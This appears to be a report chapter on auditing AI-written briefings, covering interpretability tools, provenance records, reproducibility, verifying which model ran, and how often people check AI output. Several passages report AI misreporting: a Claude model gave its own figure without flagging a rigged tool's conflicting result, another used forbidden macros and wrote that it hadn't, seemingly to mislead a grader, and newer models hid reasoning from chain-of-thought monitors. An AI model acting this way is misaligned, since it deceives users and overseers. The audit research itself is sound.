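| Attribution graph | A prompt and one piece of the model's answer | A diagram of the features that led to it |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in English | An answer in English |
| Natural language autoencoder | The activation at one token | A description in English |

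A probe is the simplest of these. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with a model that has only three neurons. Suppose their average activations are 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the model processes texts about cats. These averages define a direction, and the probe measures how far a new activation extends along it. A text with activations of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.67 and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.09, so the first text is probably about cats.

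Researchers can validate a probe on labelled texts that they didn't use to build it. An accurate probe still covers only one concept, and it shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. For example, a probe might detect that a study had no control group even if that information had no effect on the briefing. To test for an effect, researchers can push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes.

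Researchers use features to try to list all of a model's concepts at once. Single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so researchers looked for combinations of neurons with a clearer meaning. They train a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, then label each entry by examining the texts that activate it.

The labels were less reliable than they first seemed. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. When researchers used features for practical tasks such as lie detection, simpler methods usually worked as well or better.

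In late 2026 the start-up Goodfire argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. It estimated that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire also removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the same techniques would work on those companies' unpublished designs. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the work important but doesn't think it means researchers will soon solve interpretability. That seems right, because even a correct label for every neuron wouldn't explain how thousands of them combined to produce a particular sentence.

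An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular piece of output, and how much earlier features contributed to later ones. Researchers test a graph by suppressing or activating a feature and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Anthropic did this when it removed "rabbit" from a model's plan for a rhyme.

Another experiment from the same 2025 research is relevant to invented references. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, Anthropic found that Claude declines by default to answer questions it lacks information about, and that a feature for familiar subjects turns this refusal off. When the researchers activated the feature for an unfamiliar subject, the model made up an answer. This is strong evidence about one mechanism, though the method did not trace most of the computation.

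### Translating activations into words

Newer methods use ordinary English instead of the dictionary. An activation oracle is a copy of a model that researchers have trained further to answer questions about the original's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report that this approach matched or beat the best existing methods on tests designed to resemble audits.

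These oracles have serious weaknesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that are vague or made up. It also notes that the oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle can recover much of the original text from the activations and base its answer on that, just as a person could guess the briefing's conclusion from the documents. Better training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept doesn't prove that the concept was absent from the activation.

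A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It consists of two models, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from copies of the Claude model they were studying. One turns an activation into a description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

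$$\text{fraction of variance explained}=1-\frac{E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score covers only one layer, so it doesn't mean they explained 60–80% of the models' behaviour. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, it also compares lists of numbers rather than testing whether the description is true. It may partly reflect the topic of the text, too. Before the main training, the researchers trained the pair on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and this alone produced a score of 0.3–0.4.

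The descriptions often contain false details. One, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no known correct account of what a model was "thinking" to compare the other claims with.

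Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In a new version of the rhyming experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. So the description captured something that affected the output, but not reliably enough to predict the result in a single case.

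### An answer that didn't come from the tool

While testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers gave it a simple sum and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the original question, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both features influenced the answer, but the first did so more strongly.

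A user would have assumed that the number came from the tool. The answer was right, but the account of its origin was wrong, as with a citation added after the fact. The same behaviour could do more harm in a briefing. If a new report revises a well-known figure, the model might give the old figure from its training and still cite the report.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. Their reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for where 491 came from, because a graph that traces a number can't establish an intention.

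The researchers also examined a transcript from the training of Claude Mythos Preview in which the model was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. Anyone who read the script could have found the macro, but the autoencoder's descriptions also suggested a possible motive, since they referred to misleading whoever would grade the task. The model's written output didn't mention this.

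Internal evidence can also lead researchers back to training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's supposed native language, often well before the model began its reply. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples were much better evidence than the descriptions that prompted the search.

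The fairest way to compare such tools is to plant a cause for a model's behaviour and see whether people can find it. Anthropic ran a blind exercise in which four teams investigated a model that others had trained to pursue a hidden objective. In a later test based on the same model, AI agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the cause of its behaviour more often than agents without one. An organisation could adapt this for summaries by secretly instructing an assistant to favour one think tank and asking auditors to find out what was wrong.

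### What the tools could establish about a long briefing

If a model wrote a 4,000-word briefing from 40 documents, an auditor with access to token probabilities could use a removal test to list the documents that made each of the briefing's 200 or so sentences more likely. The auditor could then pick out figures that no document affected, links to pages that made no difference, and documents that influenced nothing. If the two missing evaluations had reached the model and deleting them changed no sentence, the auditor would have good evidence that the model had ignored them. The test can't determine whether the model should have used them, which is a question about fairness.

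The conclusion is harder to trace than the figures because the formula keeps all the earlier text in place. After nine paragraphs about a decline in injuries, the model will probably write that the evidence favours a lower limit even if the software deletes every document. The documents influenced the conclusion through those earlier paragraphs. To measure that influence, the auditor has to delete documents before the model writes the first sentence and have it rewrite the whole briefing many times.

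If the lead agent in a team of research agents worked from notes, deleting a note shows whether the note mattered but not which page it came from. The auditor could test a page by deleting it and repeating the investigation, but the agents might then run different searches and find other pages. Any change in the summary could be due to those differences as well as the missing page.

Internal inspection would take much longer. A 4,000-word briefing has more than 5,000 tokens, so a natural language autoencoder would produce more than 5,000 descriptions for a single layer, many with false details. Attribution graphs take a person hours to interpret. At two hours per sentence, 200 sentences would take 400 hours, assuming the method worked on an input of 40 documents. An auditor would have to choose a few important sentences, perhaps those whose cited page is not the page that most influenced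 them, and treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means.

For those sentences, the tools might show that the model had represented a study's weak design, or that a figure came from memory. They wouldn't fully explain why the briefing favoured the speed limit. That judgement may depend on many small choices of emphasis across thousands of tokens, and nobody has shown how to combine partial explanations of each token into an explanation of the whole.

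Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) said that a Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. That team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but over the previous year it had put more effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

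Neither change proves that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey's reasons include Anthropic's urgent and growing need to investigate misbehaviour and find out which parts of the context drove a model's decisions. Others are more doubtful about the long-term goal. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Anthropic's Chris Olah as saying that much of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The essay describes interpretability as very far from solved, but takes seriously the possibility that Goodfire's results will make it easier.

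Auditors may increasingly need these tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, less of a model's reasoning will appear in its chain of thought, and more will be visible only in its activations.

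To trace a particular briefing, an auditor also needs the input that produced it. An auditor who ran a removal test on different documents, or recorded activations from a newer version of the model, would be explaining a different text. If the council had saved only the finished briefing, even an auditor with the model's weights couldn't reliably trace its sentences to their causes.

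## Records that would let someone else retrace the work

A search log would be enough to reveal the cut-off behind the speed-limit briefing, but a provenance record needs several more kinds of entry to settle other questions.

| What to save | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| The exact version of every model, with the date and time | Which model wrote this, and did it have a known fault that day? |
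| The operator's instructions, the user's prompt and any saved memories | Did the wording or an unseen rule tilt the answer? |
| Settings, such as temperature, the random seed and limits on results | How much depended on chance, and did a limit exclude anything? |
| The search queries as sent | Did the system look for the right thing? |
| Every page the search returned, with its rank and the reason for any rejection | Was the selection fair? |
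| A copy of each page as the model received it | Did the page support the claim on that day? |
| Tool calls and their raw results, including failures | Did this number come from the tool or from the model? |
| Notes and drafts, with links to the texts behind them | At which step did an error enter? |
| Human edits and sign-off, with names and times | Did a person or the model write this sentence, and who approved it? |

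Software often strips a web page down to plain text before passing it to the model, which can remove a table or footnote, so the record should include both the page and the stripped text. The saved settings should cover the search software as well as the model.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a small run in which an AI agent checked two mathematical claims and kept a similar record. The agent saved the code, the complete output, and the start and end times of each tool call. Its rules required it to keep failed calls too. It also calculated hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters even one character of a file. The researchers published the whole record, so anyone can retrace the run.

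### Why running it again isn't enough

Without a record, an auditor who put the council's question to the same assistant would probably get a different answer. Chance is one reason, but a town may also have replaced its report with a newer one, or the provider may have changed the model behind the same name. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) excluded names ending in "-latest" from a survey of models because they don't refer to one stable version.

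Setting the temperature to 0 removes deliberate randomness, because the software then always picks the most probable token, but the text can still vary. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same input at this setting produced 80 different outputs.

The wording of a briefing can depend on how busy the service was, because computers round as they add, and the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice, and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but a large model does billions of additions per token. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order of these additions depends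 partly on which other requests the server is processing.

These differences rarely change the next token, but the longer the text, the more likely they are to change at least one. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming out differently, a 5,000-token briefing would have less than a 1% chance ($0.999^{5000}$) of coming out identical. After the first change, the rest of the text may also differ.

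Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but doing so slows the server. Zhao and colleagues report that the usual method reduces a server's text output by up to 74%. Their system keeps the number of requests in a batch constant by adding dummy ones. In one test, a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 88.4 with the usual method and 32.6 with theirs. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case where a single request for repeatable output cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. These slowdowns may be why, as of January 2026, operators used repeatable modes mainly for debugging and verification.

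The existing modes also don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define an inference system as deterministic if the same prompt, configuration and random state always produce the same scores for possible next tokens, down to the last bit. This is a strict standard, since most differences in the last bit would leave the text unchanged. They tested the repeatable modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang. With one small model, three of the four configurations passed every test. With another, all four failed at least some comparisons in every category. The researchers' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

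A system that gives the same answer every time on one setup may still give a different answer on another type of chip or after a software update, and the answer it repeats can be wrong.

Retracing an output means following the saved steps from the question to the text and checking each one. The council could retrace its briefing without running a model. Repeating an output, which means producing the same text again, is more useful for experiments such as source removal, where an auditor needs to know that rounding didn't cause a change in the text.

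### Proving which model wrote a text

The model name in a record is usually just what the provider reported. Bruckner points out that nothing in an ordinary exchange with a hosted model proves which model answered, and cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models deviated from the developer's version. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or storing the weights at lower precision.

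Bruckner's test relies on models being bad at random choice. The tester asks a model for a random number, colour or animal many times in four languages, then compares the pattern of answers with that of a trusted copy. Across 165 models, the full test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. A shorter version with about 120 one-word questions had an error rate of 10.6%. The whole survey cost $34.44.

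A council could easily run this test every week, but it only identifies the model the service is running now, so a test in December can't show which model wrote a briefing in March. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before they answer.

Karvonen and colleagues can test a saved text. In the kind of sampling they study, the software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

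$$z_i=\ell_i+T g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, and $g_i$ is a random number that the seed determines. A verifier with the same model, input and seed calculates the totals at each point in the saved text. The test score is the gap between the highest total and the total for the token that actually appears:

$$\delta=\max_i z_i-z_{\text{saved}}$$

The gap is zero if the tokens match and usually small if only rounding differs. When the provider had run the model as specified, more than 98% of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, and a briefing is easily that long, the method could distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy with its weights compressed to four bits.

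The test should also reveal some faults in the record, because a missing document or altered prompt would change the scores. But the verifier needs the weights and the model's full input, including any hidden chain of thought. For a closed model, the provider has to cooperate.

Cryptography could in principle prove which model ran without revealing its weights, but at the speeds Karvonen and colleagues cite for a 13-billion-parameter model, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that the provider commit to a trace of the model's internal features when it answers, so that an auditor can later check random parts of it. In a test, this added at most 2.1% computing overhead, but the provider has to set it up before anyone knows which answers will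 matter.

The date of each summary matters even when the model's name is recorded correctly. A fault in Anthropic's service once put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. A council might not be able to detect a fault like that from the version number alone, but if it had saved the dates of its briefings, it could pick out the ones the fault might have affected.

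### Finding the step where an error entered

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a Microsoft method for tracing errors through systems that summarise in stages. The method starts with a claim in the final text and works back towards the sources, checking the claim against the texts at each stage.

Suppose a subagent reads a page and writes a note, and the lead research agent uses the note to write a briefing on bus lanes.

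| Layer | Text | Does it support the briefing's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source page | Buses on Mill Road take six minutes less than before in the morning peak, and as long as before at other times. | No |
| 2. Subagent's note | Buses on Mill Road take six minutes less than before. | Yes |
| 3. Briefing | Buses on Mill Road now take six minutes less. | This is the claim |

The auditor first compares the briefing's claim with the subagent's note, which supports it, and then with the page, which doesn't. The subagent therefore introduced the error when it wrote the note. If the note had kept the page's phrase "in the morning peak", the claim would have failed the first comparison, and the fault would lie with the lead agent.

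Checking the briefing directly against the page would have shown the same error, but not which step to fix. The council can now correct the note and look for other briefings that used it.

In a real system, a claim may depend on several notes, so VeriTrail selects relevant sentences from all of them before judging whether they support the claim. If they do, VeriTrail moves back to the inputs of the texts containing those sentences. If not, it checks the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case it missed something. It stops after failing to find support a set number of times in a row.

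That number matters a lot. In a test on 560 claims drawn from 1,479 news articles, stopping after one failure caught 90% of unsupported claims, but only 55% of the flags were right. Stopping after three raised the share of correct flags to 85% but caught only 56% of unsupported claims. An auditor who plans to check every flag by hand would probably prefer stopping after one. VeriTrail did better overall than the other methods in most of the tests, but these scores measure its verdicts on final claims, not whether it identified the right stage.

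The method also requires the software to record, as it runs, which notes went into which draft, because an ordinary log lists steps in time order without showing those links. Badave, Borse and colleagues have since built a dataset for studying errors that begin in the intermediate steps of industrial agents (*Beyond Final Answers*).

### A checking framework from November 2026

Eigner and colleagues designed their framework for a time when AI produces results faster than people can read them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once. Software can check many such results, but a proof checker can confirm only that the formal statement it is given follows from the axioms, not that the statement matches what the author wrote.

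The framework freezes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. Each tool works from that list and never from another tool's code, because reusing code could carry over a misreading of the claim, and the tools' agreement would then not show that the check is right. The AI translates each check literally back into words so that it can be compared with the claim.

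In the small run, one claim gave the largest value of a function as 0.37. The exact value is $1/e$, or about 0.368, so the claim is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. The agent tested both readings. Two of the three tools proved the rounded reading and refuted the exact one, and the third was inconclusive on both. Only the author could say which reading they meant.

In the next stage, an auditor sees the frozen claims, the source and the finished checks, but not the builders' reasoning, which can't count as evidence that a check was sound. This is a good rule for briefings too, because a persuasive account of why a page supports a claim could lead an auditor to miss that it doesn't. The chain of thought still belongs in the record, because it may help explain an error that the auditor has found without it.

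The auditor proposes one of five verdicts: the check matches the claim, the claim holds but by a different argument, the check answers a different question, the match remains undecided, or a proper attempt failed. If several apply, the worst one counts. The worst verdict is that the check answers a different question, because readers would take the result as an answer to their own question.

People make the decisions at four points. They state the claims at the start, review how the system read ambiguous ones, rule on each mismatch, and accept or reject the final verdicts. A separate report lists the corrections that changed the course of the work, including those people made to the AI and those the AI made to people. It gives no overall "AI share" because a good idea and a thousand lines of code can't be measured in the same unit.

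The framework is largely untested. The run covered only two claims and stopped before the audit. The same AI wrote all the checks and translations, so it could have made the same misreading three times. Freezing the claims would be the easiest part for a newsroom or ministry to adopt because it needs no special software.

### What medical reviewers have to report

Systematic reviews try to find and combine all the studies on a question, and their authors already have guidance on reporting AI use. The main set of recommendations is RAISE. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a first version was posted in September 2024 and a three-paper version in summer 2025. By April 2026, the three-paper version had been updated twice and submitted to a journal.

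A position statement by Flemyng and colleagues (2025) sets out what authors for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and three similar organisations should report about their use of AI. Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include, but generally not AI that only corrects grammar. They should report each tool's name, version, date of use, purpose and limitations, the evidence that it is suitable, and any interests they have in it. Where practical, they should publish the prompts, outputs, data and code. In the newer reporting template in Thomas and Hair's slides, authors also report how people reviewed or overrode the output.

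In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz tell reviewers who are choosing a tool to ask whether the model version and prompts are recorded, and to consider rejecting the tool if they cannot audit its outputs.

A review could meet most of these requirements with a page of description, much less than a full provenance record. But systematic reviewers also follow PRISMA, a reporting standard that includes a flow diagram of how many records the search found and how many the reviewers excluded. Such a diagram in the speed-limit briefing would have shown "five found, three used", which might have prompted a councillor to ask about the other two.

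*Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* extracted 65 items from the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and 17 from PRISMA-trAIce, a reporting framework for AI in evidence synthesis. But the government standard describes a tool as a whole, so even a complete entry wouldn't show what the tool did for a particular briefing.

### What it costs to keep the record

A record that contains only text needs little storage. Saving forty pages of 50 kilobytes each for one briefing takes 2 megabytes, so a thousand briefings would need about 2 gigabytes. The news system in the VeriTrail study involved about 114,000 pieces of text per question, most of them shared between questions. At 1,000 characters each, the pieces for one question would take up about 114 megabytes.

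Saving the model's activations would take far more storage. For a model with 60 layers and 8,000 two-byte numbers per layer, an input of 60,000 tokens would produce about 58 gigabytes. It makes more sense to save the input and recalculate the activations if an auditor needs them, but this only works while the provider keeps the old model.

Keeping these records makes privacy harder to protect. A council officer may paste a resident's complaint into a prompt, and answers to a consultation on disability benefits can describe people's health. The council can remove details irrelevant to the work, restrict access, and delete the record once the decision can no longer be challenged. Deleting it earlier protects residents' data but can leave them unable to find out why the council decided against them.

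Saved pages may also be under copyright. A council could keep full copies for auditors and publish only the links, dates, hashes and short supporting passages. If a newspaper later changes an article, anyone with an old copy can use the hash to check whether it is the version the model used. The article can't be recovered from the hash, so this check works only if someone saved a copy.

Providers may regard their instructions and ranking rules as trade secrets. They also reasonably worry that website owners would use published ranking rules to push their pages up the results. A provider could give the customer a hash of its instructions when it produces the summary and show the instructions themselves only to an auditor, who could use the hash to confirm that they were the originals. The law may require some operators to keep logs, but a customer who wants rejected search results should ask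 for them in the contract, because nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

### What a signature proves

Content credentials are signed labels that publishers can attach to a file. The publisher's software calculates a hash of the file, adds details such as who made it and with which tool, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the keyholder signed those details and that nobody has changed the file since.

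None of these steps compares the text with its sources. If the council signed the speed-limit briefing, the signature would be valid even though the briefing leaves out the two evaluations. The details about the tool are also only as reliable as the person or software that entered them.

A signature may be more useful on the provenance record itself. If an outside body held a dated copy, someone could detect it if the council added the missing evaluations to its search log after a complaint. But the signature wouldn't show whether the log was complete when the council signed it.

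## How much checking people do, and how much an audit needs

Even a complete record is useless unless someone looks at it, and most readers don't open the links a summary already shows them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on browsing data that 900 US adults shared for March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

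Summaries appeared more often for long searches and for questions, so Pew's comparison can't show that they caused the drop. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment to test whether they do. In it, 1,065 people in the United States installed a browser extension for two weeks early in 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. A third group had to use Google's AI Mode, but many dropped out or found ways around it. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

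| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unpaid links to other sites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38%, or by 39.8% in Agarwal and Sen's later account of the experiment. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that nothing else about the extension mattered. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Removing them didn't change how people rated their searches.

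People don't always click to check a claim, though. Without an overview, they often click because they still need the answer, so the 38% measures lost visits to original pages rather than lost verification. Clicks on the links inside the overviews are a better measure of checking, and they made up only about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the 0.38 clicks per search, people opened a cited source about once in every 33 searches.

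People report more checking than the click data show. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said always. The surveys and the click data may both be right, because someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say "sometimes". Some people also check by running a separate search or reading the answer for anything odd. About 11% said they check when something looks suspicious, but that won't catch a plausible error.

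News readers' reports need a similar adjustment because most survey respondents don't use chatbots for news. In an episode of Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), a co-author of the institute's annual survey said that about 4% of respondents always or often click through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% from search engines. Among chatbot users, 42% always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations. The two chatbot figures agree, since about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week and 42% of 10% is about 4%.

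Citations can also reassure people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers had no citations, relevant citations, or random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with relevant links most. They checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. If everyone had been equally likely to check, about 64% of participants would have done so at least once. Only 42% did, so some people checked repeatedly and most never did. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), participants spent longer on their first task when it had references, but there was no evidence that they noticed invalid ones.

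### Following a wrong answer

When people don't check, they often adopt the AI's mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Their three experiments and a small online replication involved 1,372 people and seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

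| Situation | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it about 80% of the time. That figure overstates its influence, because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, although it includes cases where people never consulted the chatbot, which were nearly half of the total. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and those who got more wrong answers from it weren't significantly less confident.

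In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20%. The experiment can't separate the effect of money from that of feedback, and people who check briefings for a living rarely get feedback after each claim.

People did worse under time pressure. Across the studies, those who consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer still reached the right one 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% of the time with a 30-second limit. Reviewers in the Consult evaluation took a median of 19 seconds, though sorting short comments into themes is a different task from solving puzzles.

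*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and the researchers paid participants for accuracy. This matters for auditing because the correct verdict on a claim is often that the source doesn't settle it.

### When checking is the job

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to what an automated tool reports. It leads to two kinds of mistake. An editor may approve a false claim because the claim checker passed it, or may fail to look for a missing study because the checker didn't flag one.

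Professional training doesn't reliably make people check AI output. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filing AI-written documents with invented citations, even though lawyers know how to look up a case. They also describe an experiment in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to the software may become worse at diagnosis without it.

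None of these people were reviewing summaries of news or policy evidence, so the studies don't provide an error rate for that work. But the conditions are similar. If 98% of claims are right, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 98% of the time, and may go weeks without any sign of a problem.

### Designs that help people catch errors

The design of the checking screen can make a large difference. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge 15 AI-written answers about three science articles. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to each answer, and the third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

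| What people saw | Seconds per answer | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from each group's acceptance rate and overall accuracy, assuming exactly 30% of answers were wrong. Overall accuracy ranged only from 81% to 86%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But people who read explanations approved most of the wrong answers as well as nearly all the right ones, a problem that overall accuracy doesn't show. They were no more confident in their own verdicts than the other groups were, but they had more trust in the AI that wrote the answers.

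The test put explanations at a disadvantage, because Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer but had instructed that AI to justify the answer. An explanation that gave the case for and against might do better. When answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They also seemed to do slightly better than those with passages, perhaps because three paragraphs may not contain everything needed.

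In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, cited sources and visible inconsistencies made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, while explanations alone made them more likely to rely on answers, whether right or wrong. Highlighting the words a model is unsure of has changed behaviour in some experiments, but few products offer it. General warnings had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail were more promising, and helped people catch errors in three domains. A note that a tool often confuses who said what might therefore help more than a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes".

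People's satisfaction is a poor guide to which design works. In one experiment on choosing a car, people found searching with a language model more enjoyable, even when their decisions were less accurate.

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with nutrition decisions and found that it reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective versions least. A newsroom could do this with little effort by showing the reviewer a claim and its source, then recording their verdict before revealing the automated judge's.

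Asking for a written reason may not be enough. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify accepting an AI's suggestions for their proposals. When they accepted flawed suggestions, their justifications were most often vague endorsements, and some just repeated the benefits the AI had claimed. An auditor could instead ask reviewers to copy out the passage that supports the claim, which is harder to do without looking at the source.

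### How many claims to check

Suppose a share $p$ of claims is wrong and the checker catches a share $s$ of the wrong ones. Each randomly chosen claim then has a probability $ps$ of revealing an error, and the probability that $n$ claims reveal none is $(1-ps)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, that probability has to be 5%, so

$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-ps)}$$

| Claims that are wrong | Errors the checker catches | Claims to check |
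|---|---|---|
| 11% (about the rate in the large audit of AI Overviews) | 100% | 26 |
| 2% | 100% | 149 |
| 2% | 70% | 213 |
| 2% | 41% (as with AI explanations) | 364 |

The same reasoning shows that finding no errors proves little. If an auditor checks 60 random claims perfectly and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is $1-0.05^{1/60}$, or 4.9%. A council that publishes 5,000 claims a year could still publish more than 200 wrong ones. If the checker catches only 70% of errors, the bound rises to about 7%.

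Finding an error is also much easier than measuring how common errors are. To estimate a true error rate of 2% to within one percentage point, an auditor would need to check about 750 claims.

The auditor can estimate $s$ by planting known errors among the claims. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, $s$ is about 70%, with a margin of error of 13 points. The planted errors have to resemble real ones. One of the wrong answers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues changed a study's location from Scotland to Alberta, which is much easier to spot than a change from "reduced" to "reduces". Telling reviewers afterwards which planted errors they missed would also give them some of the feedback that seemed to help in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

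### Which claims to choose

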